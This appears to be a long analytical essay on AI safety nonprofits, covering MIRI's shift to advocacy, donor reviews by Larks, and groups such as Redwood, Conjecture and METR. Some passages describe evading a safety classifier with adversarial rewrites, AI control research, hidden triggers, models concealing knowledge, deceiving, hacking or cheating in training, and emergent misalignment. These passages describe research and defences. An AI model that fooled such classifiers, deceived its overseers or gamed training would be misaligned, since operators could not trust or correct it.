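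MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, debating with other researchers and writing up its views, which had become very bleak. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. Its newsletter stopped that July and resumed with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

### The change of strategy in January 2024

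Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, set out the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would seek an international agreement to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than people, and would use public communication to support that aim. It would continue its research, but probably with a lower priority than the other two.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some MIRI staff expected. The second was that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put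 the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum where Bourgon spoke, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. In *Malo Bourgon Statement*, Bourgon told the forum that humanity was nowhere near solving alignment and might need several generations to do it.

MIRI thought its new policy efforts were very unlikely to prevent disaster, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than MIRI's official position. They thought people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves smarter.

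Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, objected in a footnote to the same document. She agreed that a push on communication and policy could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over a longer period. She wanted more experiments and more technical work on safety standards, such as how regulators could measure whether a system is dangerous. She thought government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She also expected more from influencing companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

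Thiergart's doubts about quick regulation look reasonable so far. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat that AI poses to humanity. MIRI followed part of her advice by building a technical governance team that writes for officials, but that team mostly studies how to stop AI development rather than how to certify particular systems as safe.

The change of strategy also left some of MIRI's mathematicians without an employer. Commenters on the June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) reported that a new network had applied for money on behalf of several former staff but had received relatively little, and that agent foundations research still had no institution to host it.

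### The book, the draft treaty and the campaign

The technical governance team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computer chips used for the most advanced AI. It published a research agenda in 2025 and took part in the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. In one paper, the team compared four ways for the world to handle AI that may soon surpass people, and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team therefore had to show that a halt was feasible. It worked with Soares, Yudkowsky and others on a draft treaty, which it then expanded into a draft international agreement.

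MIRI released the draft treaty alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former directors of the White House's National Security Council endorsed it, but reviewers were sharply divided.

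Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book lacks empirical evidence. They have a stake in the question, since they published the essay through their company, Mechanize, and begin it by acknowledging that critics say their own work will destroy the world. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that Yudkowsky had long been sceptical of neural networks, yet their success had not changed MIRI's conclusions. She suggested that systems trained on human writing might pick up human values along with human knowledge.

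Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied to Collier in a discussion of the appeal that MIRI (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that the argument had never depended on the choice of technology. In his view, any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI would be extremely hard to make safe, and neural networks made the problem worse because engineers grow them by training instead of designing each part. He pointed out that AI systems were now deceiving and hacking, as MIRI had long predicted. This is evidence for the general worry, but another participant noted that the book goes much further. AI could be unsafe in many ways without killing everybody, and MIRI needs an argument about how real systems work to rule out those possibilities.

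The campaign's effects are harder to judge. In its appeal, MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but it does not name them. MIRI also acknowledges that it is too early to be confident about the book's impact. Bourgon also testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons.

MIRI's work became more varied in 2026. According to its *Announcing* (2026), staff launched AI StopWatch, which publishes daily AI news and commentary, including on topics like jobs and privacy that might interest people who have never thought about extinction. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and MIRI argued for an American-led global halt in *The Hill*, a newspaper read in Congress. At the end of a public debate with Soares, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson endorsed a treaty banning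 superintelligence. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements that support international cooperation on AI.

By autumn MIRI was announcing that the global conversation about AI had begun. It mentioned Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from company heads and more than a thousand employees, and several incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control. These events would probably have alarmed people even without MIRI's book. The book may have given people a ready explanation for them, but nobody has measured how many people it persuaded.

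### Who paid for it

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, but its audited *Financial Statements* show a total of $7.66 million. They also show that research fell from half of all spending in 2024 to less than a quarter in 2025, while outreach rose from about a quarter to half. Advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309.

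| Spending ($ million) | 2024, audited | 2025, audited | 2026, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.25 | 1.76 | 2.3 |
| Outreach | 1.76 | 3.80 | 3.2 |
| Management, operations and fundraising | 1.47 | 2.09 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6.48 | 7.66 | about 8 |

In the 2026 plan, "research" is mostly the governance team's work, so technical alignment gets only a small part of the money.

MIRI received less than $600,000 in contributions and grants in 2024. It had large reserves from donations made in 2020 and 2021, before it chose the new strategy, so for two years it could campaign without first persuading donors that campaigning was a good idea. The fundraiser of December 2025, which had a target of $6 million, was the first real test of whether donors would fund the strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8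 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it, for a total of $3.4 million. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which together was almost four times the fundraiser's total. The fundraiser and these two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

### Judging an organisation after its research has failed

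MIRI deserves credit for what it said in 2020. Outsiders couldn't see the project and money was still coming in, so MIRI could have kept describing its progress as steady, as it had in 2019.

But other researchers learned very little from the failure. They could not tell whether MIRI had carried out a sound idea badly, in which case somebody else might try again, or whether the theory was wrong and a second team could waste years repeating it. Soares did not know either, and the announcement gave no technical details that would help anyone else decide. MIRI may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an approach that fails to make AI safe could still contain ideas that make it more powerful. That reason is weaker once the people who know the work best have lost hope in it. Kwa says he became less worried about sharing his team's ideas after a year without impressive results.

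MIRI could also have allowed some assessment while keeping its research secret. Christiano and Dewey had reviewed logical induction in confidence in 2016, and MIRI could have asked people like them to review the new programme every year. It could have written down what it expected to achieve by certain dates and released those forecasts later. Sabien calls the push "absolutely the right bet", though it produced essentially nothing, and says that MIRI's estimates of its chances tend to be well calibrated. He may be right on both points, but outsiders can't check without seeing the estimates.

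One donor asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. Sabien replied that MIRI tries many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that people who want to buy a specific product should give it less money. The donor pointed out that other organisations with equally changeable plans answer such questions.

The failure of MIRI's undisclosed research is weak evidence for the strategy that replaced it. MIRI now argues that the whole field is moving too slowly, but its own programme deliberately avoided the methods that most other groups study. The programme tried to replace gradient descent, so its failure reveals little about whether researchers can make systems trained by gradient descent safe. MIRI has separate arguments for thinking they can't, and the case for a halt depends on those arguments.

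A record in mathematics doesn't predict much about how well an organisation will campaign. The book is better evidence of that ability, as Sabien suggests, but sales are several steps away from an international agreement. MIRI itself considers success very unlikely, so the lack of a treaty won't prove the strategy was a mistake, and donors will need earlier signs. They could check whether legislators copy provisions from the draft agreement, or whether people who hear MIRI's arguments still support a halt six months later. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to find out which of its arguments were working.

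## Yearly comparisons of output and budget, 2016 to 2021

A donor deciding whether to support MIRI also needs to know what the same money would buy elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was little help with this because it examined only MIRI. That December, a donor who writes as Larks and has a background in institutional investment published a comparison of the organisations working on AI risk, then published a new one every December through 2021.

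The EA Newsletter recommended the reviews and called an early version the most upvoted post in the history of the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Papers, budgets and reserves

Larks read what each organisation had published during the year and compared it with its spending. For each paper, Larks asked what it added and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway.

In 2016, Larks favoured MIRI on the second question. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, and thought MIRI's might prove useless if the way to build advanced AI was just to "add enough layers to your neural net". But nobody else seemed likely to do MIRI's research if MIRI didn't, and if MIRI was right, its work mattered more. Larks donated to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and gave a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Larks published these decisions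 in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

Larks judged how urgently each organisation needed money by dividing its cash and promised grants by its budget for the next year. At the end of 2021 AI Impacts had about $340,000, enough for half a year at its planned spending of $650,000. Russell's centre at Berkeley had about $11 million, enough for about six years at its planned $1.75 million a year. Larks saw little reason to give to an organisation with much more than 18 months of reserves, partly because it would no longer have to convince donors that its work was valuable. MIRI later showed that this could happen when it paid for its 2024 change of strategy out of old donations.

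The method favoured established organisations, since a new one has no record to judge. Larks thought this was right, because people who know the founders should fund the first few years and strangers should wait for results, much as ordinary investors usually don't buy shares in a company until it is no longer a startup.

### MIRI's budget grows and its papers disappear

Larks thought *Logical Induction* was one of the best papers of 2016. The following year, MIRI pointed to results it had posted on its own research forum, including work on how agents can stably predict one another. Larks decided not to credit these results until MIRI wrote them up as papers, because outsiders found the posts so hard to evaluate. This made 2017 look like "something of a 'down year'", though Larks acknowledged that anyone who counted the posts would think MIRI much more productive. Larks also gave MIRI no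 further credit for logical induction, which was the main reason for Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant that year. Larks still gave MIRI a significant donation.

Then MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Larks found this "very awkward to deal with". If secret research was necessary, donors should not push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas to get money. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Larks suggested that large donors could inspect the work in confidence and vouch for it to small ones, and added that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not said so publicly.

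MIRI said its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight because organisations' reports of their own success mostly reflect how optimistic or pushy they are. A year later MIRI announced that its secret research project had largely failed, so the earlier admission deserved more attention than Larks gave it. But Larks had never given the secret research much credit, and so had little to revise in 2021. A donor who refused to fund unseen work would have avoided this failed project, but would also have turned down a secret project that was going well.

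MIRI's spending roughly quadrupled during these years, as the figures in the reviews show.

| Year | MIRI | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,650,000 | $98,000 |
| 2016 | $1,750,000 | $170,000 |
| 2017 | $1,900,000 | $117,000 |
| 2018 | $3,750,000 | $140,000 |
| 2019 | $6,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2020 | $7,500,000 | $300,000 |
| 2021 | about the same | $415,000 |

### Good value at $117,000 a year

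Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Its researchers work from different places and study nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI. In 2016 Larks praised a paper in which Baum discussed how to persuade AI researchers to care about safety and warned that talk of an "AI arms race" would discourage them. In 2017 Larks called the institute's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

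Larks discussed six of the institute's papers from 2017 and six of MIRI's. Dividing each organisation's spending by six gives a crude cost per paper of about $20,000 for the institute and $317,000 for MIRI.

Larks did not calculate this ratio, and it would be a poor guide for a donor. Two of the institute's six papers were general introductions to catastrophic risk, and a third was mainly about nuclear war and comets. Three of MIRI's six mostly re-explained its earlier ideas. The others included a new approach to logical uncertainty that Larks found impressive but did not really understand. There is no accepted way to compare the value of an introduction with that of such a result. Larks admitted to having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and weighed output against budget by judgement, then donated significant sums to both organisations.

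Even a perfect measure of output per dollar would describe money already spent, while a donor needs to know what additional money would achieve. Larks pointed out in 2016 that very small organisations are cheap partly because their founders will work for little or nothing and have few colleagues to coordinate with. They lose these advantages as they grow.

The institute's later record fits this. One commenter had argued that it had never had enough money to show what it could do. In December 2018 a donor, Gordon Irlam, gave it $250,000, more than it had spent in any of the previous four years, and in 2019 it took on a second full-time staff member. It published less that year, which it attributed to timing and to choosing quality over quantity, as Adam Gleave, a donor who later co-founded FAR.AI, had recommended. In 2021 Larks discussed five of its papers and a statement on the attack on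 the US Capitol. By the same crude calculation, each cost about three and a half times as much as in 2017. The later papers may have been better, and Larks may have missed some, but the 2017 average would have been a bad forecast of the later cost per paper.

Open Philanthropy tried to deal with this problem in 2016 by asking MIRI for papers by newer staff. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake, because new employees can do well while the founders produce less and less, just as a company can buy growing businesses to hide the weakness of its main one. The two approaches measure different things, and a funder with enough time could use both.

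### Organisations that disclosed little

In 2016 Larks found no published research on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, several years after its founding. The centre had papers in peer review but could not share them. Larks encouraged it to publish so that donors could consider it in future. The centre published more in 2018, though Larks acknowledged that some of this might be older work appearing late. The output was varied and included a modification of the computer game *Civilization V* that let players research superintelligence.

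FHI was difficult to assess for a different reason. It published a lot, but Larks could not compare its papers with a budget. In 2017 FHI asked Larks not to assess it as a place to donate, which disappointed Larks because FHI would have been a strong candidate. FHI did not answer questions about donations in 2018 or 2019, and in 2021 it could not share its finances because Oxford had stopped it from raising money.

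### One reader's judgement

Larks gave little credit for policy work and public outreach. Larks argued that governments would not regulate AI usefully until leading AI researchers agreed that they should, and that pushing for rules too early would turn those researchers against safety. Larks thought outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. By that standard, MIRI's campaign since 2024 would count against MIRI. Larks also considered the ethics of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which prioritises preventing suffering, "quite misguided". Larks stated these preferences openly, so readers with other views could allow for them.

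Gaps in Larks's expertise limited the comparisons. Larks didn't check most of the proofs and could not follow some of the mathematics, including that of *Inductive Coherence*, the forerunner of logical induction. Larks found essays much easier to evaluate than technical papers, but thought the papers much more valuable. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were better qualified to judge mathematics, but they had looked at only five results from one organisation.

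In 2021 Larks had many conflicts of interest and could not disclose them individually, so he told readers to assume that one might affect any organisation in the review. A reader objected that this warning was too broad to be useful and suggested marking each organisation as a mild or a strong conflict. An earlier draft had similar labels, but Larks removed them because another ethical constraint made it difficult even to reveal that a conflict with a particular group existed.

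Another reader wanted Larks to rank the organisations, or at least say which deserved any funding. The reader estimated that ranking the 23 organisations would take fewer than 84 pairwise comparisons. A ranking would have been easier to use and criticise, but it would have made one person's impressions look more exact than they were.

### Joint papers, slow results and software

Researchers from different organisations often write papers together. Larks usually listed a joint paper under its first author's organisation, and in 2016 gave MIRI only partial credit for *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* because the lead author, Jan Leike, was not on its staff. One reader pointed out that Larks had credited a paper by an intern at Russell's centre to another organisation. Another asked why Larks had left out infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI considered some of its most interesting public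 work of 2020. Larks agreed that it seemed to belong to MIRI and said it might go in later.

Some of the best work did not help donors choose between organisations. Larks thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was arguably the best paper of 2016, but most of its authors worked at Google or at universities, and no nonprofit in the comparison could take credit for it. By 2021 much of the best research came from companies that did not need or want donations.

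A yearly review is also published too early to assess most of the effects of that year's research. Larks named the paper on learning from human preferences as possibly the best of 2017, years before the method became standard in commercial AI systems. Larks judged well which work would be influential, but nobody could have known then how companies would use it.

Larks occasionally looked further back. In 2021 Larks checked what the 2018 and 2019 winners of Open Philanthropy's fellowships for AI doctoral students had published since 2019. More than half seemed to have written nothing relevant to AI safety, and only two had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowships were partly meant to build a community, but Larks saw limited evidence that the winners worked together.

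Ought, the nonprofit whose staff later moved to the company Elicit, was hard to assess because its main product was software. It spent $1.4 million in 2021, and Larks listed one paper under its name, a test of how well AI systems sort real-world texts into categories. A reader could not see how its research assistant, also called Elicit, related to safety. One of Ought's founders explained that Elicit breaks a hard question into steps that people can understand, such as finding relevant papers and summarising them. Training AI systems on such steps might be safer than training them only on the final answer, if it worked as well. The explanation is plausible, but to check it, a reviewer would have to test the software against systems trained only on final answers.

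### Was the Bay Area worth the cost?

From 2018 Larks stated a mild preference for organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Larks argued that the area was very expensive and "dysfunctional both politically and socially", and that its AI safety community had attracted several cult-like groups. Larks also thought donors seemed too inclined to support people who lived near them.

In 2021 a reader objected that Larks should look at results instead of relying on general arguments. The reader suggested comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London, or Russell's centre with researchers at Oxford, and said that staff had moved between these places often enough to make the comparisons informative. The reader added that no other region came close to the Bay Area's record of producing technology companies.

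Larks doubted that such messy data from so few organisations could settle the question. Larks also considered location useful only for guessing at things one couldn't observe directly, and had little need to guess how productive a centre was after reading its papers. Larks thought, without having checked, that their own support in past years had gone more to Bay Area organisations than to others.

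This was a good reply, but it leaves little of the original preference. An organisation's budget already includes Bay Area rents and salaries, so a reviewer who compares papers with budgets and then marks an organisation down for being expensive counts those costs twice. Location would be more informative about a new organisation with no papers, and the reader then asked how much difference Larks would expect in that case. But by Larks's own argument, people who know the founders should fund new organisations, and they have better evidence than location. The worry about unhealthy groups is harder to dismiss, because publications wouldn't reveal them.

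### The last review

By December 2021 the method was less useful for choosing a research organisation. Many of the organisations that Larks admired were companies or already had plenty of money, and others disclosed too little. MIRI had about $30 million, enough for five years, largely because of donations in cryptocurrency. Larks asked the organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer.

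Larks gave to the fund despite its poor public reporting, mainly because it supported individual researchers whom small donors couldn't easily find. The fund's website was about eight months out of date and omitted 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, though Larks had seen adequate information in private. One reader asked which research organisation Larks would have chosen if such funds had not been an option. The answer would have been useful, since the fund's managers had to make the same choice.

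Larks advertised for a research assistant for the next review because collecting information was taking time away from analysis, but that review never appeared. Larks later explained that the series had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people it helped. The posts received many votes, but so did posts that took much less effort.

Some donors told Larks that the reviews had helped them, sometimes years afterwards, but they rarely said how much. Larks's favourite example was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Comments under the 2020 review are slightly better evidence of the reviews' influence. One reader had used it to assess organisations quickly during a donation-matching campaign, and another had become more inclined to support the Long-Term Future Fund.

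Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, offered to pay for the past reviews and to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023. The offer came after the years when a new review would have been most useful. In 2021 Larks had expected large grants from the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Donors then had good reason to ask which organisations were running out of money, but Larks was no longer collecting the figures.

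### Lists without rankings

The yearly "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety, which began in 2023, are the nearest thing to a successor. The latest edition, for 2025, is mainly a list of research agendas. Each entry has a short summary and a count of papers, and most name some of the researchers and funders. Many also estimate how many people work on the agenda full time. The review also records whether an agenda assumes that making AI safe will be about as hard as expected, harder, or as hard as it could be.

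Only companies have their own entries. The 2025 edition lists 21 papers for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 12 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta, and none for xAI or the Chinese companies. Nonprofits are listed under the research agendas they pursue. Redwood Research, for example, is under "control", research on getting useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to undermine its operators.

These figures are too rough to measure productivity. The edition lists 22 papers on control and estimates that 5 to 50 people work on it, which is 0.4 to 4.4 papers a person. It lists six papers and three people for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, or two papers each. By number of papers alone, Kosoy's group might be several times as productive as the control researchers or less than half as productive. The edition gives too few sums of money to calculate output per dollar.

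The shallow reviews are better than Larks's at showing which problems researchers are working on. They cover several hundred papers, including company research, and a newcomer can quickly find everybody who studies a particular question. But they lack the budgets and reserves that Larks listed for donors, and the simple statements of whether each organisation wanted money. In 2021, Larks reported that Redwood had ample funding and was not looking for donations from the public. Because the shallow reviews focus on technical work, they also leave out much of what groups such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute do.

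Donors also lost an independent critic. Larks would say that an argument was unconvincing or a paper added nothing new, and would disclose which organisations Larks had donated to. Such criticism could have helped *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, which identified six suitable nonprofits but had no method for ranking them.

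## Independent research groups since 2021 and the critiques of their productivity

Larks stopped comparing organisations just as many new ones were appearing. From 2021 researchers founded a series of independent groups to study large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. Two of these groups, Redwood Research and Conjecture, each raised about $10 million before they had published much. In 2023 a group of anonymous critics called Omega asked what the two groups had produced with that money.

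### New models and new money

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. Safety researchers who had been reasoning about hypothetical systems could now test some of their ideas on real ones without working for a large company. In 2021 EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, released GPT-Neo, a smaller, similar model that anyone could download.

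Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, began making grants in February 2022. By August it had awarded $18.7 million to named AI safety projects, and its total for the field may have been about $32 million. Many people thought the field had more money than good projects to fund, so a new group had little reason to stay small.

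FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Redwood never received the $6.6 million the FTX Future Fund had awarded it. The Alignment Research Center, another new group, decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Some other grantees had to pay money back. Conjecture, whose investors included FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had discussed its plans in August with the fund's team and about 15 people who helped choose its grants. It raised much less than it wanted from effective altruists and turned more towards venture capitalists.

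The collapse also took up other funders' time. Open Philanthropy set up an application form for groups that had lost FTX money. The person taking over much of its technical safety grantmaking worked full-time on these applications in November and December, and so was slow to contact several academics recommended by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI. The bankruptcy may have delayed grants to people who had never dealt with FTX.

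### Redwood's attempt to prevent injuries

Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito led Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that had ten staff by October 2021. Redwood said its board consisted of Thomas, Christiano and Karnofsky. Its first big project aimed to prevent rare disasters. An AI system that behaves well 99.9% of the time is still unacceptable if the other 0.1% includes a catastrophe, and ordinary training does little to prevent failures that rarely come up.

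Redwood practised on a harmless task with an arbitrary rule. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that read three sentences of a story and generated the next one. The rule was that the new sentence must not describe anyone being injured. GPT-Neo, with extra training on fan fiction, generated the sentences, and a classifier estimated the chance that each one contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

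Redwood trained the first classifier on 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. It then used adversarial training, searching for inputs that fooled the classifier and training the classifier on them. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss, though other contractors who labelled these examples found an injury in fewer than half. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples to make another 12,514. For a final set of 4,904, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimated probability of an injury.

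The first version of the paper reported that filtering cut the share of sentences with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. But the original classifier achieved this before any adversarial training, because Redwood had set a very strict threshold. In the published version, by Ziegler and colleagues, the system rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of an injury, and so discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers still liked the sentences that got through about as much as unfiltered ones. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set.

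Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool deliberately. In a fairly small experiment, it roughly doubled the time contractors needed.

| Average time to find a sentence that fooled the classifier | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of these results, calling the tone "overly positive". Its staff had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury, and they admitted they had fallen well short. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, Thomas had produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. A reader found that GPT-3 could spot the violence if told to go through the text sentence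 by sentence. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since Thomas had designed the sentence to fool a different model, and that the important question was how easily an attacker could fool whichever model was in use.

The staff blamed several of their own choices. They had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so the contractors wrote borderline injuries and few obvious ones. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-back set of examples harmless, though most contained injuries.

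The task was a poor model of the danger Redwood was worried about, which was a capable AI that fully understands what people want and does something else. The classifier failed because it misunderstood sentences. A larger classifier would have made fewer mistakes without teaching anyone much about that danger. Redwood also did not think it had shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because there were still so many things it could change.

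NeurIPS still accepted the paper, so a count of conference papers would include it as a success even though the researchers considered it a disappointment.

### Redwood gives up on interpretability

Redwood next worked mainly on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt explain in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026) why they abandoned it. Greenblatt had come to Redwood to help teach a machine learning course and stayed to do research.

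By late 2022 Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a way to score an explanation of what a model is doing. A researcher swaps out internal activity that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct, then measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Redwood applied this to explanations people had proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. During the same period, Greenblatt was trying to understand how very small models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many small rules, with corrections to the rules and further corrections to those, and no simple way to write them all down. He never published most of this work.

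That December, Redwood was running a programme to train people in interpretability research. During a week's break, Shlegeris grew more and more doubtful that the subject was worth so much effort. He now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability, and should have thought harder about how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would need. In another project from about this time, Redwood tried sophisticated ways to detect a hidden trigger in a model and was slow to notice that simple methods worked better.

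Later in 2023, Redwood settled on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems that may be working against their operators. After their first paper on it, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, but kept it open.

### Conjecture and its secrets

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI. The three founders made Conjecture a for-profit company because they thought this would let them raise money faster and still choose their own safety research. Its backers included Nat Friedman, former head of the software site GitHub, and Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe.

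Conjecture's first agenda combined interpretability with theories of how language models behave. The best-known result was a long essay, "Simulators", by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. They argued that a model like GPT-3 has no single set of goals and is better understood as a simulator that can play many characters, depending on the text it is given. Conjecture also ran Refine, a programme to produce independent researchers with new agendas, but its organiser said it did not achieve its aims.

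In July 2022 Conjecture published a policy on withholding research that might help people build more powerful AI. The policy kept projects separate, so employees might not know what a colleague was working on, or even that the project existed. Only Leahy, as coordinator, had access to every secret and private project. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. Many people praised the idea, but by Conjecture's account nobody else publicly committed to it.

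The policy resembled MIRI's and hindered outside criticism in the same way, but it gave one person more control. If only Leahy could see all of the company's research, only he could judge whether, taken together, it was making AI more dangerous. Omega also pointed out that the policy was not legally binding and that Leahy had previously led a group devoted to doing its research in public. Investors and donors could not treat the policy as permanent, although Leahy's earlier change of mind did not prove that he would change it again.

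In November 2022 Conjecture replaced its first agenda with cognitive emulation, an attempt to build limited systems that reason in steps like a person's. It withheld many of the details under its own policy, so outsiders could not tell how it planned to build them. Many of its interpretability researchers left. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a program that transcribes speech, and in December 2024 it published a plan for "cognitive software" based on the same general idea. Leahy and Alfour also began campaigning against building superintelligence, and in 2024 they helped write *The Compendium*, a long public case for stopping it.

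### Other groups that changed direction

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. It first worked on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people watching still see a diamond. In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but no proposal solved the whole problem. Its theorists then turned to the more mathematical question of how to formalise arguments that make a claim likely without proving it. Christiano left in 2024 to join the American government's AI Safety Institute, and Jacob Hilton took over.

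METR began inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when Beth Barnes started a team to test whether new models could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves to other computers. OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test GPT-4 and Claude before their release. The team became independent in 2023. In 2025 METR found that the length of the software tasks the best AI systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months. It now also reviews the risks posed by whole companies.

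Ought is older than these groups. Before it built Elicit, it tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them up, giving each participant a few minutes and only part of the problem. When language models became good enough, Ought had them do the steps instead. Elicit is now a company, so it has to satisfy customers who may have no interest in the original safety idea.

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in 2022. In one of its first projects, researchers trained an opponent to attack KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into a particular kind of blunder, though it would have lost to an ordinary amateur. This was good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a glaring weakness. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes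 the organisation's later plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance division, and train at least 20 fellows annually.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which prioritises preventing suffering, is older and much smaller. Jesse Clifton stepped down as its executive director in January 2025, and one of the two people who replaced him left that August. During these changes, the center narrowed its agenda to two subjects, one of which is "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. For example, two systems that might otherwise fight could agree to draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in the fight, and avoid the destruction.

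The centre also studies how training gives language models unpleasant personas. Its researchers contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks the model for the bad behaviour during training so that it is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. In concurrent and later work, Anthropic found that this helped prevent models that cheat in training from becoming malicious more generally. The centre asked donors for $400,000 for 2026.

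### Omega on Redwood

Omega published its critique of Redwood at the end of March 2023. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, its members described themselves as two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience, and others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing their names would be professionally unwise. They covered only organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, and left out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticised them. They wanted newcomers to hear criticisms that usually stayed in private conversations. They also planned a critique of Anthropic, but the series stopped after Redwood and Conjecture.

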